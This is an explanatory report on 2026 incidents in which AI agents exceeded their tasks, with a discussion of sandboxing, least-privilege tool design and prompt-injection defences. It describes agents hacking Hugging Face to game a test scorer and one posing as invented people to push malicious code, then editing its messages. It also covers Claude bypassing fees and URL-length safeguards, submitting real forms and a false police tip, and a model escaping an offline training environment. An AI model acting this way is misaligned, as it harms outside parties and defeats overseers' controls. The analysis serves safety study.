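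Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff back to the test. By then, the test's agents had also taken control of some of OpenAI's research systems. The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

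OpenAI stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and cut the test environment's outside connections. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. It has since added more layers of isolation, as well as monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

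### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that most were trying to learn how the scorer, the program that would mark their answers, worked.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, largely because they hoped to find clues there. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could simply have submitted the flag.

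The two accounts differ less than they seem to. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were also interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30.

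These numbers are rough. METR's staff didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They acknowledge that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also chose the dates for the inquiry and could remove confidential details. The inquiry didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

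METR's finding that agents knew they were exceeding their task is better supported, because the agents often wrote that they were. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few agents held back. One decided not to join because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would manipulate a real person. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already established on the board joined in. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

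### Breaches in other security tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests in which a misconfigured environment had left the internet connection open. Security tests of Meta and Google models have also led to breaches. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results. The list shows that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, but it doesn't show how often such incidents occur, because it leaves out runs without incidents.

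The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did count those runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge on simulated networks that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

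AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. The sandbox did protect AISI's own systems. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

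The average of 8% hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A standard 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 11% to 35%, but the true uncertainty is wider because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The zero in the last row is weak evidence about any one model, because it covers only 44 runs among five models.

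### From security tests to ordinary use

AISI's figure applies to capable models attempting hard hacking tasks with an open internet connection and some filters turned off. Asking an agent to book a flight involves almost none of these conditions. AISI also saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

To measure how much the conditions matter, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which it gave agents the standing instructions and scaffolding of its coding product and tested them on ExploitGym again. The agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. Nobody has shown that the same reduction would apply to a different test, but if AISI's 8% fell by a factor of 100, about 800 runs in every million would still go wrong. Few customers set their agents hacking challenges, so the rate for ordinary tasks could be far lower, but neither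 experiment measured it.

An earlier episode at OpenAI is more relevant to ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the files by breaking through the package store, and failed. The task was ordinary office work, except that the agent couldn't finish it by permitted means. Customers' agents will often be in the same position, because links break and websites refuse requests, though they have safeguards that the training run lacked.

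### Whether the agents "went rogue"

The phrase "went rogue", used in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, became common in coverage of both incidents. Others reject it, including Archer and Suhendra, who think the models simply continued the story they were in. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, with some caution. According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts. A stunt seems unlikely to have produced over a thousand transcripts for outside researchers to read, most of them embarrassing to the company.

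The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blames negligent security, and there is plenty of evidence for that. OpenAI's staff had seen agents take over the store and use it to talk to one another, and the company then put tens of thousands of agents back to work with a rebuilt version of the same store. In AISI's case, nobody was watching the agents in real time. Negligence explains why the agents got so far, but not why they tried. Careful staff might also have failed to stop them, because some of the flaws the agents used were unknown even to the store's maker.

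Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI's report contains good evidence for this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time through a web page that had no such setting. It took control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded. During part of one training run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and became more likely to share data with one another through unapproved channels.

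OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to stay within scope, calling the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. OpenAI's description fits the agents' written reasoning but doesn't explain their behaviour. Misra's account gives a cause, and Guerrero-Saade's explains why the behaviour did so much damage. The three accounts are compatible, and the evidence supports all of them.

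Most of the agents were still trying to get a pass mark, though they had discarded the rules about how to get it, so "rogue" is misleading if it means that they had acquired a purpose of their own. But dozens risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, so "just completing the task" doesn't quite describe them either. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated when others asked it to end its run early as an experiment, then agreed because it thought it already had almost no chance of passing. OpenAI suspects that the agents' readiness to collaborate came from training with an official tool for working together, where helping other agents is beneficial. If so, that training did not also teach them when they were allowed to cooperate.

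### What would have stopped them

A narrower model would not have helped in these tests, because any model able to take them, even one that could only hack, would have had the skill that the agents misused. In ordinary products, though, the need for that skill counts in favour of specialist models. A model that only knew spreadsheets could not have attacked the package store on 8 May.

Giving agents bounded tasks, as Drexler proposes, doesn't clearly solve the problem either. He expects an agent with a limited goal to have little reason to gather power. Each of OpenAI's agents had one flag to find and a limited budget, yet they still collected passwords and administrator accounts. Drexler could reply that the budgets were too generous, since some agents could run for days, and OpenAI did find that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. But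 an agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to attack other people's systems if it can't achieve that goal otherwise.

Narrower permissions would have helped more. If the store had given each agent a separate, read-only supply of approved packages, agents could not have used it as a message board without first breaking its controls. AISI could have let its agents download tools but not open accounts or send messages, and it is now building finer controls of this kind. But permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents were good at finding flaws in such software. OpenAI therefore now wants several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them.

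Better sandboxing would probably have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's test didn't require the open internet. It would not have protected the people AISI's agents tried to deceive, because AISI had connected those agents to the internet on purpose. A product that books flights also has to reach other people's websites, so protecting those people depends on what the product is allowed to do there and on whether the model stops when it should.

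## Why Anthropic and OpenAI cut models off from the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had cut some of their models off from the live internet. Anthropic did this for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its models, and OpenAI did it while training its most advanced models. Neither restriction applied to products, so both companies kept selling agents that browse real websites.

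OpenAI acted mainly because its models had broken out of closed environments. Anthropic had also found problems in routine tasks such as looking up data and filling in forms, which are much closer to what customers ask an agent to do.

### Searches, forms and a university's server

Anthropic found the three breaches it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search missed a batch of transcripts, in which the company later found a fourth case, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the four.

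On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of lesser misconduct by Claude. The model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It had also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or a digital access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

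In the server case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool for a scientific calculation when it hit an error. The model found a flaw in a program on the university's server, used it to run commands there, and completed the calculation. A person with the same problem could have written to the university or reported that the tool was broken. A scorer that checked only the final number would have rated Claude's answer above either of those responses.

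The incidents involving forms were more mundane. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

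In its false tip to the Philadelphia police, Haiku wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic thinks, based on the transcript, that the model was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company says it may revise this view as it studies the case.

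Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the required fee. In an evaluation, it used access tokens that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers. It found a similar way into a state agency's database while an Anthropic researcher was using it for internal work. These cases are less clear-cut than that of the university's server because the agencies' websites sent the tokens to visitors, but the fees are fairly plain evidence that the agencies wanted people to pay for the data.

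An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in June 2026. If it was looking up health statistics, it made the same kind of error as Claude did, but with more sensitive records. If it was testing security, the case is more like the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Persistence and plain mistakes

Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence. When Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This description fits the cases involving the university's server, the paid data and the shortened addresses.

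Anthropic limits the length of the addresses that some of its tools accept, to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5, got around this safeguard by using shortened addresses. They may have treated the limit as a technical obstacle to opening a long address. No damage was reported, but the workaround matters for anyone who hopes to control an agent through its tools.

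Persistence explains the forms less well. Haiku wasn't trying to overcome an obstacle when it expected another confirmation page, and no obstacle led to the police tip. These were mistakes about what a button would do or whether the page was real. A model that persists too much has to learn when to give up, but one that misreads a page might be safe enough if a separate program held every form until someone approved it.

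UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic attributes some of the behaviour to flaws in its own training environments, which could have led models to believe that finding loopholes would earn a reward. Misra explained the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in much the same way.

Anthropic also judged that its alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend, was insufficient for search and computer use. It is now extending that training beyond coding to cover both, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This fits the worry that safe behaviour learned on some tasks may not carry over to others, but it isn't a clean test, because coding and browsing differ in many ways and some of the flawed exercises taught the wrong lesson.

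### How serious the cases were

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins. The Tribune reports that, to the company's knowledge, none involved customer data or its own internal systems. The Philadelphia police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. But they said the fabrication was serious, even though their safeguards had limited its impact, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

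The harm was small partly because the police had a spam filter and the State Department never processed the incomplete applications. A small office that reads every message by hand might have spent a morning on a false tip. Anthropic could not count on such protections, because in the police case it had let the model work on randomly chosen pages.

Finding only a handful of these cases in 481 million transcripts doesn't show that they almost never happen, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the reviewers were looking for something worse. A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model encountered a live form or a restriction, and measure how often it did the wrong thing in those runs.

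In response, Anthropic stopped running some public evaluations or moved them offline, and it began to remove or repair the training environments that rewarded workarounds. It also built tools that detect and block suspicious web actions. In tests, these tools blocked every reported case. That is a minimum requirement, since Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like, and the tools' performance on unfamiliar workarounds will matter more. UA.News reports that the company also plans to move its internal agents to centralised infrastructure with stronger isolation and more frequent monitoring. This is needed because a ban on live access in evaluations would not have prevented the case involving the state agency's database, which arose in a researcher's own use of the model.

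### The escape from OpenAI's offline world

On 20 September, a frontier model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. A misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, caused this. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model used the connection to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training and restarted it on 1 October.

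On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without internet access. According to its post on X that day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had already removed live access and built an "offline world", a stored version of the web in which models could learn to browse, search and use applications. The model that escaped on 20 September escaped from this offline world, so the policy was already in place before the incident, although some reports treated it as new. The incident is therefore good evidence that a company can wrongly believe it has removed live access, and it does little to show that removing access is enough.

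Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents look for other ways out of the offline environment. The agents ran on its models with the strongest hacking skills and, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, used hundreds of billions of tokens. The environment was still connected to a few outside services that handled measurements and logs or checked users' identities. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate an agent from the real machine it runs on, and found a way to pass messages between machines that were meant to be isolated.

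OpenAI nevertheless says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Both findings can be true if every route was narrow, difficult to use or visible to the monitors. In that case, keeping the agents offline depends partly on someone noticing an alert and acting on it, and in June OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert.

OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and contributed fixes to open-source software, including the Linux kernel. It has also reserved computing power for continuous attacks of this kind. The results of these attacks now form part of its safety cases, the written arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to bypass security, though OpenAI acknowledges that stronger models may find weaknesses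 that today's models missed.

### Why not simply unplug the data centre?

Keeping agents off live websites is much easier than cutting every connection to the computers they run on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that complete separation would mean research groups "would essentially have to be embedded in data centers in Iowa", or wherever the machines are. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes him as calling this a huge overhead. He wasn't sure the security benefits would justify it for a company that did it alone.

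An OpenAI security engineer gave more everyday reasons in a post on X. Training runs need tools and resources, and thousands of researchers keep creating, testing and changing the environments in which models train. Any of these changes can open a security gap, but adding restrictions can break someone's work. OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face incident, it paused runs of frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, but had to go through the remaining workloads one by one. The company said the tighter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

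OpenAI said that complete isolation isn't feasible at present because certain monitoring and testing processes need outside connections. If the company cut the connection that carries its logs, it would close a possible escape route but also stop its staff from watching for escapes. It could put the staff and their equipment inside the data centre, but that is the expensive arrangement Adler described.

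OpenAI's later tests weaken Adler's doubt about the benefit of disconnecting, because attacking agents found flaws in nearly all the connections that remained. His point about acting alone is harder to answer, because the company that disconnects bears the delay, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face and to rivals who keep training at full speed. A rule that bound every developer would at least remove the rivals' advantage.

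### What a saved web can teach

OpenAI's offline world gives agents browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but the pages come from indexed and cached web content. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. This is plausible for many skills, since an agent can learn from saved pages how to search, compare sources, follow links and find the right box in a form. Saved pages also let researchers give two versions of a model an identical task, whereas on the live web a fare might rise between the two tests.

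Saved pages run out quickly once the agent starts to make choices. An airline's search form might offer 50 destinations, 300 dates and between one and nine passengers, which makes

$$50 \times 300 \times 9 = 135{,}000$$

possible searches. A copy with 1,000 saved results covers less than 1% of them. For the rest, the developer needs a program that imitates the airline and invents the answers. UNN mentions simulated versions of the internet alongside cached ones, and such simulations can respond to anything the agent enters. But their surprises are limited to those that a developer, or another model, thought to include.

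OpenAI sells a much simpler version of the same idea to organisations whose administrators don't want ChatGPT to reach live pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version. An agent trained offline may never see a fare rise between the search and the payment, or a seat disappear while it fills in a passport number, so it may learn to trust what it read three steps earlier. Developers can simulate such changes, but only if they anticipate them.

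Because there are no real recipients, a developer can test an agent on 10,000 imitation police forms and count how many it submits without wasting any detective's time. She also knows the right answer in each case, because she built the form and decided whether the agent had permission to send it.

This matters for training because a penalty works only when the scorer notices the offence. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing its task and loses $\lambda$ points if the scorer catches it bypassing a restriction. If the bypass leads to success with probability $w$, and the scorer catches it with probability $d$, the agent's expected reward for trying is

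$$w - \lambda d.$$

An agent that stops and reports the problem scores 0 points. Suppose $w = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 2$. In an offline world where the developer planted every restriction, $d$ might be 0.9, so the bypass is worth $0.6 - 1.8 = -1.2$ points and the agent learns to stop. On the live web, the scorer may not know which restrictions the agent met. If $d$ is 0.1, the bypass is worth $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ points and the agent learns to bypass restrictions.

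So a model doesn't automatically learn about consequences by using a real website. When Haiku sent its tip to Philadelphia, it received no penalty, and Anthropic didn't notice until much later. Online or offline, the model has to learn about consequences from the scoring, and good scoring is easier offline.

Developers can also waste this advantage. If an exercise gives full marks for reaching a confirmation page, and nothing bad ever follows, the agent learns that pressing "submit" has no bad consequences. If the developer leaves out restrictions because they get in the way of the exercise, the agent similarly learns to act as if there were none. A model trained this way could be excellent at filling in forms but have no experience of deciding not to submit one.

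### From the copy to a customer's browser

An agent that trained offline will meet things on the live web that the copy didn't contain, such as redesigned pages, people who reply, and new kinds of hostile text. How much this matters depends on how common these situations are and how badly the agent handles them. Let $u$ be the share of live tasks that involve something missing from the copy, $r_{\text{old}}$ the rate of harmful actions on familiar tasks and $r_{\text{new}}$ the rate on the others. Then

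$$r_{\text{live}} = (1-u)\,r_{\text{old}} + u\,r_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the agent causes harm in 1 of every 100,000 offline tasks and in the same share of similar live tasks. If 2% of live tasks contain something new, and the agent causes harm in 1% of those, the overall live rate is about 21 in 100,000. These figures are made up, but they show how a few unfamiliar situations can account for nearly all the harm. More practice on the familiar 98% would hardly lower the rate.

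A model may also mistake the live internet for a simulation. In each of the four break-ins that Anthropic examined, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the real internet. Those cases don't show the effects of offline training, since the error came from the testers' instructions. But a model that has practised only on copies of web pages may be more likely to treat a live page as another copy. Anthropic's research model made a related mistake when it lost its practice form and submitted the real one. A developer could reduce this risk by training the agent to treat every page as real unless the software around it guarantees otherwise.

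OpenAI has a reasonable argument for different rules before and after release. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. A half-trained model with strong hacking skills is a bad candidate for live internet access, even if the finished product will need it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes how protections change at each stage. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Once customers have the model, the company relies on the model's alignment and on safeguards in the product.

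The model leaves the sandbox just as it gains access to customers' accounts. From then on, a lot depends on its alignment, which Anthropic found insufficient in its own models for search and computer use. At least one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, is a product that anyone can use.

Products have protections that tests may lack, including requests for approval before important steps. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to Anthropic's cases by arguing that companies should go further and assume from the start that a model is compromised. Entrepreneur reports that he wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down any model in the middle of a task. That would help with a long break-in, but hardly with a form, which takes one click to send and so has to be checked beforehand.

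Another way to narrow the gap is to keep the product offline too. OpenAI says some regulated workspaces get cached or indexed web access by default. A lawyer searching for old judgments may lose little from this, but someone booking a flight would see outdated fares and be unable to buy a ticket.

### What would justify reconnecting

Anthropic will keep the restriction on its evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune. OpenAI says it will train without internet access until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it didn't explain what those improvements would be. As of its 18 November account, OpenAI was still keeping frontier training off the live internet.

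A more definite condition would state which actions count as failures and how rarely they must occur. If $n$ independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that an agent sends a forbidden form in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a company would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. A company that has searched 481 million transcripts could manage that many, provided that its detector doesn't miss the failures.

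But 300,000 clean runs on saved pages would only establish $r_{\text{old}}$. To learn about $r_{\text{new}}$, someone has to watch the agent on live sites. A developer could start with pages that the agent can read but not change, then add forms on websites whose owners have agreed to take part. Monitors could hold each submission until a person had reviewed it. This would be slow, and the participating sites might be tidier than the rest of the web, but it would be a better way to discover the remaining errors than a tip about a real murder.

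## Agents limited to one job by their tools and permissions

A company can limit in advance what a model is able to do by choosing which functions it can call and writing ordinary software to check each call. The company then doesn't have to prove that the model behaves well everywhere before putting it to work. This follows an old rule of computer security called least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access its task needs. A program that prints payslips, for example, needs to read salaries but not change them.

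Under a companion rule, complete mediation, software should check every action, not just the login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take there. Hong and colleagues found that developers of test agents often neglect both rules. In one widely used airline test, an agent could cancel a flight that had already departed because only a sentence in its instructions forbade it.

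### An airline's support agent

A hypothetical airline builds a support agent on a general-purpose model for customers who have logged in to its website. The airline's checks resemble those that Hong and colleagues built. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What the model fills in | What ordinary code checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | Booking reference | The booking belongs to the logged-in customer |
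| Look up a flight | Flight number and date | The flight exists |
| Cancel a booking | Booking reference | The customer owns it, has flown no part of it and has pressed a confirmation button |
| Pay a refund | Booking reference and amount | The fare is refundable, no refund has gone out already, and the amount is at most €200 and no more than the customer paid |
| Pass to staff | A short summary | The summary is under 1,000 characters |

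Suppose a customer writes that she can't travel on Friday and wants her money back. The model reads her message and proposes to cancel booking K7Q2. The code looks up the booking, confirms that it is hers and that the flight hasn't left, and shows her a button with the flight's details. When she presses it, the code cancels the booking. The model then proposes a refund of €180, and the code runs the checks in the fourth row before issuing it. If a check fails, the model receives a short explanation, such as "this fare is not refundable", and can offer her something else.

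The safety of this design depends on details such as where the customer's identity comes from. Here it comes from her login. In one of Hong and colleagues' checks, the model supplies the customer's ID and the code compares it with the name on the ticket. That catches accidental mistakes, but a model under an attacker's control could supply the ticket owner's ID if it had it.

The refund tool also has no field for a card number, because the money goes back to the card that paid for the ticket. The model never receives that number, so it can't reveal it. Peter Vincent, chief technology officer of Outerlimit, a company with a commercial interest in agent security, thinks this kind of limit is more important than supervision. He points out that if you give an agent your card details, they can leak even if you approve every payment.

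A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. At 1,000 conversations a day, a €200 refund in each could add up to €200,000, so the airline might also require staff to approve each payment once the day's refunds exceed €5,000.

Hong and colleagues describe other checks that would suit this agent. Code can block every tool until the login succeeds, keep other passengers' details from reaching the model, and show a fixed cancellation notice instead of one that the model writes. They judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%) for three kinds of agent. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. The share was 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant and 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical figure is the least reliable, because AI models wrote those requirements.

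Code can't enforce a polite tone, stop the model from inventing facts or decide what counts as an explicit request. One airline rule tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues mention a cruder version that code could enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". A stranded passenger who writes "who is paying for my hotel?" would get no compensation under that rule. A company has to decide whether the cruder rule is better than trusting the model's judgement.

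### The same model with a browser and a command line

A developer could instead give the same model a browser logged in to the airline's staff website, and a command line on an office computer. The model could still cancel bookings and pay refunds, but its tools would be "click at this point", "type this text" and "run this command". Before a click at position (412, 630), the code has no booking reference or amount to check, and the button there might pay a refund or delete a passenger's record. The developer could write software to interpret the page, but it might stop working whenever someone redesigned the site. Commands are even harder to check, because one line of text can contain an entire program. The staff account probably also shows every passenger's bookings, although the agent needs only one customer's.

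Hong and colleagues' medical test included a milder version of this comparison. GPT-5 worked with patient records through either two general tools, which could send any request to the records system, or eight narrow ones, one for each operation. The researchers then added checks to the narrow tools. The table also shows their airline and car tests, in which the tools stayed the same and only the checks changed.

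| Test and model | Tools | Runs that broke an enforceable rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | Narrow | 52% | 36% |
| | Narrow, with checks | 0% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Narrow | 20% | 68% |
| | Narrow, with checks | 0% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | Narrow | 21% | 59% |
| | Narrow, with checks | 0% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | General | 39% | 64% |
| | Narrow | 23% | 59% |
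| | Narrow, with checks | 0% | 67% |

The code rejects every call that breaks one of these rules, so the zeros were guaranteed. The experiment could have shown that the checks stop agents from finishing their work, but it didn't. The airline gains are too small to distinguish from chance (24 tasks out of 50 instead of 18 with GPT-4o, and 35 instead of 34 with GPT-5), but the car assistant's gain is large enough to distinguish from it. Hong and colleagues think the explanations help, because a model that learns why its call failed can try an acceptable one instead of finishing with the wrong result.

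Narrow tools without checks helped only partly. When a simulated user tried to manipulate the medical agent, the agent broke a rule in 78% of runs with the general tools and 62% with the narrow ones. So a short list of tools isn't enough if the model can pass them any input. Writing the checks also takes expertise. The researchers left out ten medical rules that code could have enforced, because they didn't know enough about details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

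### Prompt injection

A support agent reads text from strangers, some of whom may want to control it. Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who writes that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

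The *ToolHazard* experiments showed that training can make a model harder to fool, but nobody has made one that is impossible to fool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger welcomed Meta's admission and added that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed the weakness could be fixed.

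Suppose a customer of the airline uploads a hotel bill containing a line of tiny white text that tells the agent to refund €5,000 to an account the text names and email the passenger list to an outside address. If the model is fooled, the scoped agent still can't send email, choose where a refund goes or see the passenger list. It can refund at most €200, and only for the customer's own refundable booking. It might also tell her something false, which no permission prevents. If the agent with the browser were fooled, it could search the staff site for the list, log in to a webmail service and send it.

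Scoping doesn't make the model any harder to fool. If attackers plant $N$ hostile texts, each one fools the model with probability $f$, and the agent's permissions allow a loss of at most $L$ each time, the expected loss is at most

$$N f L.$$

Training lowers $f$ and scoping lowers $L$, but attackers choose $N$, and sending another email costs them almost nothing. If $f$ is 1% and they send 1,000 emails, about ten will work. With $L$ at €200, the airline would lose up to €2,000. If the agent had access to the company's bank account, the first successful email could empty it.

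### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The most damaging use of prompt injection is often to steal data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because an attacker needs the first to give the agent instructions, the second to have something to steal and the third to get it out.

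Meta's example of an agent with all three is an email assistant that summarizes new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. A stranger could email it a request to find the latest password-reset message and forward it. To guard against this, the owner could let it read only mail from people she knows, block it from searching her old messages, or have it draft replies for her to send, but each restriction removes something she wanted the assistant to do.

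An agent that can fetch any web page can also send data to anyone who runs a website. It can put a stolen code at the end of a web address, and whoever runs that site will see the code when the request arrives. This risk can be hard to spot because the tool only fetches pages.

Meta has adopted a broader version of the rule. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes it: within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties, which are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* adds that if a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

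An agent with only two of the three properties in Meta's rule can still do harm, although the diagram that goes with the rule labels every such combination "Safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip without being attacked, and it had only two of the properties because its instructions ruled out personal data. An agent that reads only trusted files can still delete the wrong customer's records. Meta's rule is meant to defend against hijacking, not to prevent ordinary mistakes, so a company that follows it still needs to limit what each tool can do.

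A restriction that applies only within a session can fail if the agent keeps notes between sessions. For example, an agent might save a note from a hostile page on Monday and read it on Tuesday with the customer database open. The hostile text then reaches private data, unless the software treats the note as untrusted too.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Some designs let an agent read hostile text without letting that text determine the agent's next action. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Hong and colleagues describe it as separating control flow (the order of the steps a program takes) from data flow (the information that passes through those steps).

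Suppose you ask an agent to send the hotel invoice to the address in Anna's last email. In a design of this kind, a model given only your request writes the plan: find Anna's last email, take the address from it and send the invoice there. The email's text can supply the address, but it can't add a step that forwards your passwords. If someone has tampered with the email, the invoice could still go to a false address, so CaMeL also restricts which data may go to whom.

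This design's weakness is that a person or a model must settle the plan before the work starts. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, object that CaMeL's fixed plans support only single-turn tasks. If you ask an agent to do whatever is on your to-do list, nobody can write the steps until the agent has read the list.

### Permissions written for each request

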